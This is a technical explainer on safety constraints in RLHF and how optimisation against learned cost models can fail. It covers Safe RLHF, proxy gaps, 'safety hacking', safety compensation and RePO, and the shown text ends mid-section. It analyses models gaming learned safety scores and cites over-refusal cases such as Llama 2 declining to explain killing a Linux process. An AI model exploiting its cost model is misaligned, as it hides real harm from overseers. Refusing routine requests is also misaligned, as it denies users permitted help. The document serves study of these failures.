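# Over-optimisation against learned safety cost models, and when safety constraints in RLHF fail

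## What it means for a learned safety constraint to hold

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because much of what they want from an assistant is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. ChatGPT made the method famous. It is now one part of a longer series of steps called post-training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

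An answer that people rate as helpful can also be dangerous, such as a complete, well-organised reply to someone planning a crime. One response is to train two neural networks to score answers, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The training procedure then pushes the average reward up while keeping the average cost under a limit, which is the safety constraint. The constraint applies to the cost model's scores, and whether it also limits harm depends on facts that the training run does not measure.

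### Three stages of training

The standard RLHF recipe has three stages. The usual reference for it is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy for the later stages. "Policy" here means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

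Then comes preference modelling. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much quicker than writing an ideal answer, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single ideal answer to write. A second network learns to give each response a score that accounts for the choices. It is typically a language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

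P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. When they are equal, the model predicts an even split among annotators. When r_A is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% will choose A, and when r_A is higher by 3, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. This hardly matters for a reward model, because the optimiser only has to raise the score. But a cost model is used with a constraint, "cost at most zero", which has no meaning until something fixes where zero lies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which brought the constrained version to language models, fixed it with additional labels marking each response as safe or unsafe.

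In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. No human reads these responses, because the reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgements.

### Charging for distance

Left to itself, this last stage can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, into repeated phrases or outright nonsense that happens to score well. So developers charge for distance, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

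KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y, π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and after training the two are equally likely. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

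in units called nats. A policy that has not moved scores zero. Practitioners often say "KL distance", but the word is loose, because swapping the two policies in this example gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. The direction that RLHF uses weights each term by the new policy's own probabilities, so the charge is heavy where the new policy often gives a response that the reference policy almost never gave.

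### The constrained objective and the gap it leaves

With a cost model added, the training problem takes the form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write down:

maximise E_π(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E_π(c) ≤ τ

E_π is an average over the training prompts and policy π's responses to them, and the KL term is also averaged over prompts. The learned reward is r, and the learned cost is c, with higher values meaning more harmful. The weight β sets how strongly moving away from the reference policy is penalised, and τ is the threshold for the average cost. In practice, the algorithm enforces this limit by maximising reward minus a multiplier times cost. It raises the multiplier when the average cost is above τ and lowers it when the average cost is below τ.

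Harm itself appears nowhere in this problem. Write h for the true cost, the harm that careful human judgement would assign to a response. Then, for any policy whatever,

E_π(h) = E_π(c) + E_π(h − c)

The identity holds because the right-hand side adds c and then subtracts it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, similarly splits true utility into learned reward plus an error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between true and learned reward the "proxy gap". The identity requires h and c to be on the same scale, so raw cost scores must first be calibrated against human judgements.

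Training controls only the first term on the right. The second is the average amount by which the cost model understates harm, and computing it would take the careful human judgement that the cost model is meant to replace. Both averages are taken over the trained policy's responses, which differ from the responses that annotators labelled. Rearranging the identity shows that the average true cost stays at or below τ exactly when the average understatement is no larger than τ minus the average learned cost.

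The two-response example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose A is a safe answer and B is harmful in a way the cost model misses. Zero divides safe from harmful and is also the constraint's threshold. The cost model scores both answers at −1, but the true costs are −1 for A and +4 for B.

| | Reference policy (A 0.9, B 0.1) | Trained policy (A 0.5, B 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average learned cost | −1 | −1 |
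| Average gap | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average true cost | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The learned cost in the training log stays at −1 throughout, one unit below the limit. Someone who had carefully measured the gap between learned and true cost before training would have found it to be 0.5 and wrongly concluded that a one-unit margin was enough.

Ordinary optimisation can produce that shift. Chittepu and colleagues show that, for a fixed multiplier, the best policy's probability for each response is its probability under the reference policy times exp((reward − multiplier × cost) / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, a reward lead of about 2.2 is enough to raise B's probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Because the two learned costs are equal, the multiplier cancels out, so raising it would not lower B's probability.

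### Frozen models and a moving policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace over-optimisation to proxy objectives that come from "static learned models". The reward model and the cost model are static because developers fit them once, on one collection of labelled responses, and then freeze them. Each policy update changes the responses that these frozen models have to score.

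Liu and colleagues note that if the optimised policy produces responses from a different distribution than the one annotators labelled, good predictions on the labelled distribution do not guarantee good predictions on the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this mismatch the reward-model generalisation gap and adds that stronger optimisation may move the policy further from the labelled responses. If a cost model agrees with annotators on 95% of held-out examples, that figure measures its accuracy only on the labelled distribution.

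Optimisation also shifts probability towards outputs that the learned reward scores highly, and these can be bad outputs. A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible outputs, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature. On the starting model's outputs this reward looks informative, because the better of the two common outputs gets the higher score and the third is rare. But the third output has enough of the spurious feature to score highest, which requires a lead of more than 0.75 on that feature over the best output. Optimisation therefore shifts probability to the third output, even though it is the least acceptable.

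With a separate cost model, most of this push comes from the reward. Among responses whose learned cost is acceptable, training favours those with high learned reward, and for some prompts the harmful responses score well on helpfulness. Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a question about how to become a serial killer, where the fuller, better-structured answer is rated more helpful but the refusal is rated more harmless. If the cost model wrongly accepts a full answer like this, the reward model is likely to rank it near the top. A mistake on a low-reward response would do much less damage, because training doesn't make such responses more common.

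### Four conditions

A limit on learned cost keeps real harm at the level developers want only if four conditions hold. The statistic being limited must express what developers want. The optimiser must meet the limit. The cost model must be accurate on the new policy's responses. The prompts people send after release must resemble the training prompts.

The choice of statistic is the easiest of these to overlook because it is settled before training starts. Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to satisfy the constraint, found that reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee this, and constrained the average instead. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average to zero, so even with a flawless cost model and a perfect optimiser, the constraint would allow the tenth response. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the response contains,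 so rude remarks and working poison recipes call for different statistics.

The first term of the identity shows whether the optimiser meets the limit. The idealised theory assumes that at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold, and that the algorithm finds the best policy among those that comply. A real run takes noisy steps based on samples while the multiplier is also changing. Developers generally release a single checkpoint from such a run, and proving that the last policy converges to a solution is a research problem in itself, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses. A failure to meet the limit is at least detectable, because anyone can sample fresh responses to training prompts, run the cost model on them and compare the average with τ.

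The cost model cannot be used to check its own accuracy on the new policy's responses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) assumes that a true but unknown safety function exists alongside the learned one, and defines safety hacking as the selection of an output that passes the learned test but fails the true one. The paper studies the filtering of finished samples, but the definition also applies to training. If the cost model scores a harmful response as safe, which is called a false acceptance, the constraint does not discourage the policy from producing it. The opposite error is less dangerous, because training then moves the policy away from a harmless response and the policy only loses some usefulness.

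E_π also averages over prompts, so whether the constraint holds depends on which prompts users send. Suppose a policy's average true cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and +5 on hostile ones, and 10% of training prompts are hostile. The overall average is −0.4, which meets a threshold of zero. If 20% of the prompts users send are hostile, the same policy averages +0.2 and exceeds the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues, who set their multiplier on a small sample of prompts, warn that this calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones in deployment. The example above changes only the proportion of hostile prompts. Users can also send kinds of prompt that were absent from training, and then the average cost on hostile prompts may also change.

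### Over-optimisation, and two things it resembles

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the learned score keeps improving while the true quantity stalls or gets worse. In the classic example, a reward model's score and real quality rise together early in training, but later the score keeps rising while quality falls. Goodhart's law describes this pattern with the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

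Under a constraint, once the learned cost reaches the threshold, lowering it further does not improve the training objective. The learned cost may then stay flat for the rest of the run while the reward keeps improving. Over-optimisation against a cost model therefore includes the case in which the learned cost stays within its limit while the true cost rises. A developer watching for a suspiciously good cost curve could miss this.

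A policy can also be too harmful because it has not been trained enough. In that case the learned cost is usually still above the threshold, the learned and true costs are falling together, and more training helps. With over-optimisation, more training makes the policy more harmful, so a developer who confuses the two problems will make the wrong decision about whether to keep training. Telling them apart requires measuring both costs at several points during training, because either problem can leave the finished policy too harmful.

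Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, judged by the same metric. In over-optimisation, Lambert argues, the policy really has improved on the metric, but the metric was never quite right. In *Lecture 9* of the accompanying course, Lambert calls this a problem of measurement, not generalisation. Cost models seem to be open to both problems. If the annotators' guidelines left out some kind of harm, the metric was wrong from the start. But a cost model can also reproduce its annotators' judgement faithfully on the responses they saw and misjudge responses unlike them, which is a failure to generalise. Fresh labels on the new policy's responses can fix the second fault, but not the first while the guidelines stay the same.

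Excessive refusal often has a name confusingly similar to over-optimisation against a cost model. Dai and colleagues use "over-optimizing for harmlessness" to mean that a policy gives up too much usefulness in exchange for safety. The best-known case dates from 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Lambert attributes such refusals largely to an overly cautious period of development rather than to the algorithm. Under the definition used here, they don't violate the safety constraint, because a refusal has a low true cost even when it leaves the user without help.

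The two faults can still occur in a single response. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists superficial refusal patterns among the ways a policy can score well while failing the intended objective. For example, a reply might open with an apology and a warning, then supply the dangerous instructions. If the cost model associates the apology with safety, it will give the reply a low cost, and a refusal count based only on opening sentences will include the reply.

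## Training the cost model and finding where it is accurate

A cost model's accuracy on a new policy's responses depends partly on how its developers trained it and whose responses they trained it on. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues published the labels, the training loss and the test results from three rounds.

### Two sets of labels

Crowdworkers judged each response in two stages. They first checked it against 14 kinds of harm, ranging from terrorism and child abuse to lying and "controversial topics, politics", and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk under any of them. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, ranking them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

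Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made workers' answers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Two workers still disagreed about safety about a third of the time, even though the project had kept only 70 of about 200 candidates after a test and researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch.

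The cost model learns from the yes-or-no safety label and the harmlessness ranking. Its training loss doesn't account for which of the 14 harms a response involved, so the label-based part of the loss penalises missing a bomb recipe no more than missing a rude remark.

### Why zero needs an anchor

For one pair of responses, the cost model's loss is

loss = −ln σ(c_w − c_l) − ln σ(s_w · c_w) − ln σ(s_l · c_l)

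where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The response that workers ranked as more harmful has cost c_w, and the other has cost c_l. The sign s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison, which shrinks as c_w rises above c_l. The other two are classification terms, which shrink as harmful responses move above zero and safe ones move below it.

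Comparisons alone do not determine the cost model's zero point. Workers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the zero point could differ between prompts, and no single threshold could correct for that.

The classification terms remove this freedom. For example, two safe responses with costs of −1 and −3 have a total loss of 0.49, of which the comparison term contributes 0.13. Adding 4 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the total to 4.49, because both safe responses now have positive costs, which classify them as harmful.

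Dai and colleagues trained a cost model without these terms, using only the first round's comparisons. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing. Safe and harmful responses overlapped so heavily in cost that the researchers could not find a workable threshold. A model trained with the full loss ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched 95.62% of the labels, so the labels seem to have improved the ranking as well.

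The anchor also makes the score interpretable. Dai and colleagues show that each classification term amounts to a comparison with an imaginary zero-cost response, exactly on the border between safe and harmful. If the model is well calibrated, a cost of −3 therefore corresponds to about a 5% chance that annotators would label the response harmful. This probability indicates little about how bad the harm would be. An unmistakable insult can score higher than a vague hint about building a weapon. Only the annotators' comparisons between responses carry information about severity, and each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

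### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiment began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B. In each round, the current policy generated three to six responses per prompt, workers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models. They then trained the policy with a multiplier that updates automatically during the run. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers red-teamed the latest policy, looking for prompts that drew unsafe responses, and added those prompts to the prompt set.

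On the evaluation set, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the two models' answers, Beaver-v3 also scored 363.86 points higher for helpfulness and 237.98 higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess. Refusing every request would not have produced the helpfulness gain.

Because people supplied these labels, the result is evidence about true cost. It is good evidence that the whole procedure worked on those prompts, but weaker evidence that a limit on a frozen cost model works, because every round added fresh labels and prompts aimed at the previous policy's weaknesses. The researchers also compared checkpoints within each run, partly by human evaluation, to find one "sufficiently trained but not over-optimized". No comparison run kept the first cost model for all three rounds, so nobody knows how much of the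 improvement depended on relabelling.

The cost model's own test results look at first like a record of drift:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that wrote the labelled responses | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Safety classification accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Safe responses among labelled pairs | 49% | 70% | 89% |
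| Highest false acceptance rate the accuracy allows | 9% | 52% | 100% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published counts of safe and unsafe pairs, assuming each test set had the same mix as its round.

Both the cost model and the test data changed each round, so the fall from 95.62% to 84.54% does not show that a cost model lost accuracy as the policy moved. Each round's test responses came from the policy that began the round, before any training against that round's cost model. Measuring such a loss would require scoring the second round's labelled responses with the first cost model, since Beaver-v1 wrote them after training against that model. Dai and colleagues do not report this figure, but they released the data and code from all three rounds, so others could compute it.

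Harder examples probably explain part of the fall. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer, then compared a small concealed knife with a semiautomatic gun, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues call this partial harmfulness and describe it as an intermediate state on the way to a policy that is both helpful and harmless. A cost model trained mainly on plain refusals and plain compliance may well have difficulty classifying such a response.

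The mix of labels also changed between rounds, which makes the accuracy figures even harder to compare. In the first round, about half the responses were harmful and only 4.38% of all responses were misclassified, so the false acceptance rate cannot have exceeded 9%. In the third round, a model that called every response safe would have scored about 89%, slightly more than the trained cost model's 85.88%. The errors outnumbered the harmful responses, so the cost model could have scored 85.88% even if it had missed every harmful response, though it probably did much better than that. Dai and colleagues chose among candidate cost models by test accuracy, which favours lenient models when most of the examples are safe.

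### The case against comparison-trained costs

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that training on comparisons makes the cost model less accurate. Even when two responses are both harmless, they must be ranked, and the loss raises the cost of the less safe one. This can push its cost above zero, the boundary between harmless and harmful. K responses to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels, so in their view the comparisons outweigh the labels as K grows. In the paper's example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and with about five responses the best-fitting cost for a slightly less safe one is +0.1.

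The example counts each safety label once, but Safe RLHF's loss averages over pairs and includes both labels for every pair, so the number of labels counted grows as fast as the number of comparisons. For one pair, the comparison pushes the second response's cost c up with strength σ(−0.9 − c), and that response's safety label pushes c down with strength σ(c). The two balance at c = −0.45, which is still on the safe side, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change the balance. Comparisons do pull the costs of safe responses towards zero, which leaves less room for other errors, but the claim that they must push those costs past zero is false for Safe RLHF's loss.

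Examples and tests support the second criticism, that the cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a response explained how forensic laboratories detect poison. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 means unsafe, the Safe RLHF cost model gave it 0.598 and the replacement gave it 0.02. The XSTest benchmark has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Of the Safe RLHF policy's answers to the harmless prompts, the old cost model classified 18 correctly and the replacement 225. The human figure was 221.

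The replacement is an ordinary classifier. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompt-response pairs labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons between responses. The data included many harmless responses full of sensitive terms. They labelled anything that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose.

To compare the two cost models, they had two policies, one trained with Safe RLHF and one with the new method, each respond to 1,000 prompts, and human experts judged the responses. The final column below gives limits calculated from their counts.

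| Policy that wrote the responses | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Harmful among those accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 | at most 11% |
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 72 | at least 25% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 | at most 23% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Replacement | 898 | 56 | at least 35% |

The limits follow from the counts for 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy. The replacement model accepted 786 as safe, and experts confirmed 714 of those, so at most 286 of the 1,000 were harmful. The other 72 it accepted were harmful, which is at least a quarter of all the harmful responses. Since at least 72 responses were harmful, the 8 harmful ones that the old model accepted were at most 11% of the total harmful responses.

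Pandit and colleagues' counts show that the replacement correctly accepts about eight times as many safe responses, although they describe it as about eight times better at identifying unsafe ones. Accepting more safe responses makes the model more useful, because a cost model that rejects nearly everything gives the policy little signal about what to do instead. But in constrained training the dangerous mistake is accepting an unsafe response, and the replacement makes more of these mistakes.

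The replacement did far better when the researchers trained it on Safe RLHF's training data and tested it on 1,000 examples from the matching test data. It missed only 8 of 534 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe ones. The old cost model missed none but flagged 422 of the safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported between 84% and 96% for the old model on Safe RLHF data, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. Because the old model's errors were all false alarms, they are consistent with a shifted zero point, which a different checkpoint or input format could conceivably cause.

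The strongest evidence for the replacement cost model is the behaviour of policies trained with it. Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's policy training method and changed only the cost model. On the 200 JailbreakBench prompts they used, which are designed to get round a model's safeguards, people judged 71.0% of responses safe, up from 57.0%, and 64.5% both safe and helpful, up from 47.0%. When they also replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, the share judged safe rose to 91.5%.

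Dai and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. When they used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss. However, the newer classifier started from a model that already had safety training, and its data included jailbreak prompts. These differences could explain its success even if comparisons do no harm. Both designs use safety labels to set the zero point of the cost, and the evidence does not settle whether adding comparisons to those labels helps.

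### Accuracy on other models' responses

Most direct tests of safety classifiers under distribution shift use guard models, which screen the prompts or responses of a deployed system. Guard models resemble cost models in architecture and labels, but these tests don't train a policy against them, so the results probably understate the errors that optimisation can cause.

The clearest early comparison is *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which scored guard models separately by which model had written the response. It used F1, which combines the share of harmful responses a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama-Guard3 had an F1 of 91.2 on responses from the model Starling and 60.0 on responses from Llama 2. Several other guard models also did worst on Llama 2. Part of the difference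 could be arithmetic, because F1 tends to fall when harmful responses are rare, and Llama 2 is a cautious model. A policy trained under a safety constraint is supposed to become cautious too, so its cost model will face the same difficulty.

The guard models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that several of them made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the best-calibrated model had confidence that differed from its accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, averaged over the response benchmarks. A strongly negative cost is therefore only weak evidence that an unfamiliar response is safe.

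*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran a larger test, comparing four safety judges with human labels on responses from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. Judges are classifiers, like guard models, but researchers use them to score experiments. Across changes of model, attack and subject, the judges' accuracy was on average only slightly better than chance. It would be higher in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This filter removed most clear refusals, which are easy to classify. It also removed any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot give an overall false acceptance rate.

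A safety classifier can score well in validation and still fail on data unlike its training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a shared competition, describes a multilingual safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on a test set with a different distribution. The team calls this the "validation illusion" and attributes it to choosing a model on data similar to its training data, which favours features that stop working elsewhere.

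Wording seems to affect how safety models judge a response. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that guard models are sensitive to how a response is phrased even when its meaning stays the same, and *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures how often judges miss harmful responses when the style changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) calls this problem the refusal-cue shortcut.

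The JailbreakBench results also show a small sign of this kind of mismatch. Pandit and colleagues had both people and WildGuard, an outside classifier, judge four policies. WildGuard's share of responses rated safe was three or four percentage points lower than people's for the three less safe policies, but higher for the safest one, at 93.5% against 91.5%. On 200 prompts, two points is four responses, so this could be chance. The comparison is worth repeating with more prompts, because an evaluator that becomes more lenient as policies improve would overstate the safety of the policies that developers want to release.

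Monitoring the cost model's scores is of limited help. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares the recent distribution of a classifier's scores with an earlier one and raises an alarm when they differ. Its method for recalibrating the classifier after an alarm often failed. During constrained training, the alarm would be hard to interpret because the training is meant to change the cost scores. The alarm would also not go off if harmful responses received the same low scores as the safe ones they replaced.

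### Checks to run before training

The first useful measure is the false acceptance rate for each category of harm, which is the share of responses people label harmful that the cost model scores at or below the threshold. An overall rate can hide a category in which the model misses nearly every harmful response. Policies certainly fail more often in some categories than in others. On JailbreakBench, people judged 12 of the Safe RLHF policy's 20 responses on malware and hacking to be unsafe, but only 2 of 20 on economic harm.

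Small test sets cannot support strong claims about a classifier's accuracy. Pandit and colleagues report 98% accuracy for their classifier on a held-out jailbreak set with 27 safe and 21 unsafe responses, and it caught all 21 unsafe ones. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true false acceptance rate as high as 13%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 harmful responses per category without a miss, or 826 across 14 categories. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 per category, or nearly 4,200 in total. Developers who can't label that many could focus on the categories where one failure does the most damage.

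The method for finding harmful responses matters as much as the number found. If an automatic judge picks the candidates, human labellers never see the harmful responses it misses, and other judges trained on similar data may well miss them too. So people should also label a random sample of the responses that the cost model accepts, and a further sample of accepted responses with high learned reward, since training the policy will make those more common.

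All of these measurements describe the policy before training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) notes that reward models commonly become inaccurate as the policy's responses change. A short pilot run shows some of this change in advance. The developers train the policy with the constraint on for part of the planned run, sample responses at two or three checkpoints, and have people label them without seeing the cost scores. They then compare the false acceptance rate at each checkpoint with the rate on the reference policy's responses to the same prompts.

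With an anchored cost model, developers can also check whether a given score still corresponds to the same rate of harm. People should label about 5% of responses with a cost near −3 as harmful. If they label 5% of the reference policy's responses at that cost as harmful but 20% of the pilot policy's, the cost model now understates harm, and a margin based on the reference policy's rate will be too small.

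Labelling takes most of the time. Each round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours of training, two weeks of annotation and one week of quality control. If a pilot run goes badly, that is a reason to collect more labels before the main run. A good pilot is reassuring only up to the distance from the reference policy that it reached, and the full run will usually move the policy further.

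## Choosing what to constrain: the average, each response, or the worst cases

A cost model gives each response a number, and developers then have to choose which summary of those numbers to limit. In Safe RLHF, the strict limit that Dai and colleagues first tried was

c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy gives

They replaced it with a limit on the average plus a margin d:

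E_π(c) + d ≤ 0

The margin is meant "to exert control over the probability of generating harmful responses", but the control is loose. If the cost model never scores a response below −10 and the margin is 5, nearly half the responses can still be unsafe, scoring above zero, as long as the rest score −10. In general, if the lowest possible cost is −M, a margin of d only guarantees that the unsafe share stays below 1 − d/M.

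Constraining the average is still the default. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee, but that guarantee also applies to the average.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named the resulting problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a policy answers two prompts with learned costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the cost model scores the second response as unsafe. They call such a policy "expected safe", and call a policy "critically safe" only if every response scores zero or below.

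An average constraint can encourage this pattern as well as allow it. The multiplier applies to the raw cost, so lowering one response's cost from −10 to −12 improves the training objective as much as lowering another's from +5 to +3. If the policy can more easily make a refusal firmer than repair a harmful answer, training can focus on the refusal. Adding easy prompts with very low costs also brings the average down, which leaves room for more unsafe responses to the hard ones.

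To isolate the effect, Peng and colleagues started from the same model, Alpaca-7B, but varied the training prompts. On one set of prompts, the model's average learned cost was below zero before training, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. They then trained it with Safe RLHF and with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), using five random seeds for each method. In the last steps of training, about a third of each 128-response batch was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few responses under RePO. Safe RLHF did not require a further reduction because its constraint on average cost had been met from the start.

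The cost model did the counting in this experiment, so the result concerns only the choice of statistic.

### Charging only for unsafe responses

RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, max(c, 0), which is zero for a safe response and equals the cost for an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example the positive parts are 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, and the −10 no longer offsets anything. Since positive parts cannot be negative, their average is zero only when every response is safe. RePO therefore maximises

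E_π(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E_π(max(c, 0))

and Peng and colleagues prove that, if λ can grow without limit, this is equivalent to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up.

In each training step, the algorithm splits the batch by the sign of the learned cost. Safe responses contribute only their reward to the update. Unsafe ones contribute reward minus λ times cost, with the result divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. The algorithm then raises λ in proportion to the positive part of the cost, averaged over the batch. Because that average is never negative, λ can never fall, so the researchers capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. The cap turns the strict limit into a strong penalty. Even without the cap, a language model could not meet the strict limit exactly, because it gives every possible response at least a tiny probability.

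The results below use each starting model as the baseline. The first three columns of figures come from the reward and cost models used in training, and the last comes from GPT-4o.

| Model and method | Change in average learned reward | Average learned cost | Scored safe by the cost model | Rated safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
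| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92 even though almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe, another case of safety compensation. RePO did better on both safety measures for both models, without losing learned reward. That fits the argument that an average constraint encourages needless caution on prompts that are already safe, and that removing this incentive lets the policy be more useful.

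The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of the rectified term, although Peng and colleagues describe it as a test of that term alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the policy that Dai and colleagues had released, not with a new run under matching settings. For Llama3.2-3B, they ran both methods themselves, but RePO's learning rate was two and a half times as high, and RePO also scaled the reward signal down to a twentieth. Either difference could account for some of the gain.

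The two safety columns are far apart, but their levels are not directly comparable because most of the prompts GPT-4o judged came from other datasets. The changes from the starting model are more informative. Starting from Alpaca-7B, RePO cut unsafe responses by 93% according to the cost model and by 63% according to GPT-4o. Safe RLHF cut them by 83% and 36%. The smaller reductions under GPT-4o may be due to harder prompts or to over-optimisation against the cost model, and no human labels are available to separate the two.

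A third method in the study, SACPO, gives some support to over-optimisation. It trains directly on preference pairs, whereas Safe RLHF trains against the cost model. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model scored 80.72% of SACPO's responses as safe, well below Safe RLHF, but GPT-4o rated SACPO above Safe RLHF, at 59.50%. On Llama3.2-3B, however, SACPO did worse than Safe RLHF on both measures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

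A weakness of RePO is that it stops penalising a response once its cost falls to −0.1, so responses could gather just below that limit. If the cost model is calibrated as Safe RLHF intends, annotators would label 48% of responses with that score harmful. The average costs in the table are far below zero, so most responses evidently did not stop there. Developers who want a wider margin can penalise max(c + 3, 0) instead, which sets the limit at about a 5% chance of a harmful label but also penalises safe answers scoring between −3 and 0. Peng and colleagues tested on safety datasets, so their results don't show how often RePO refuses harmless requests.

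### A fixed penalty on the average

Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, also uses a positive part, but puts it in a different place. It maximises

E_π(r) − λ · max(E_π(c) − τ, 0)

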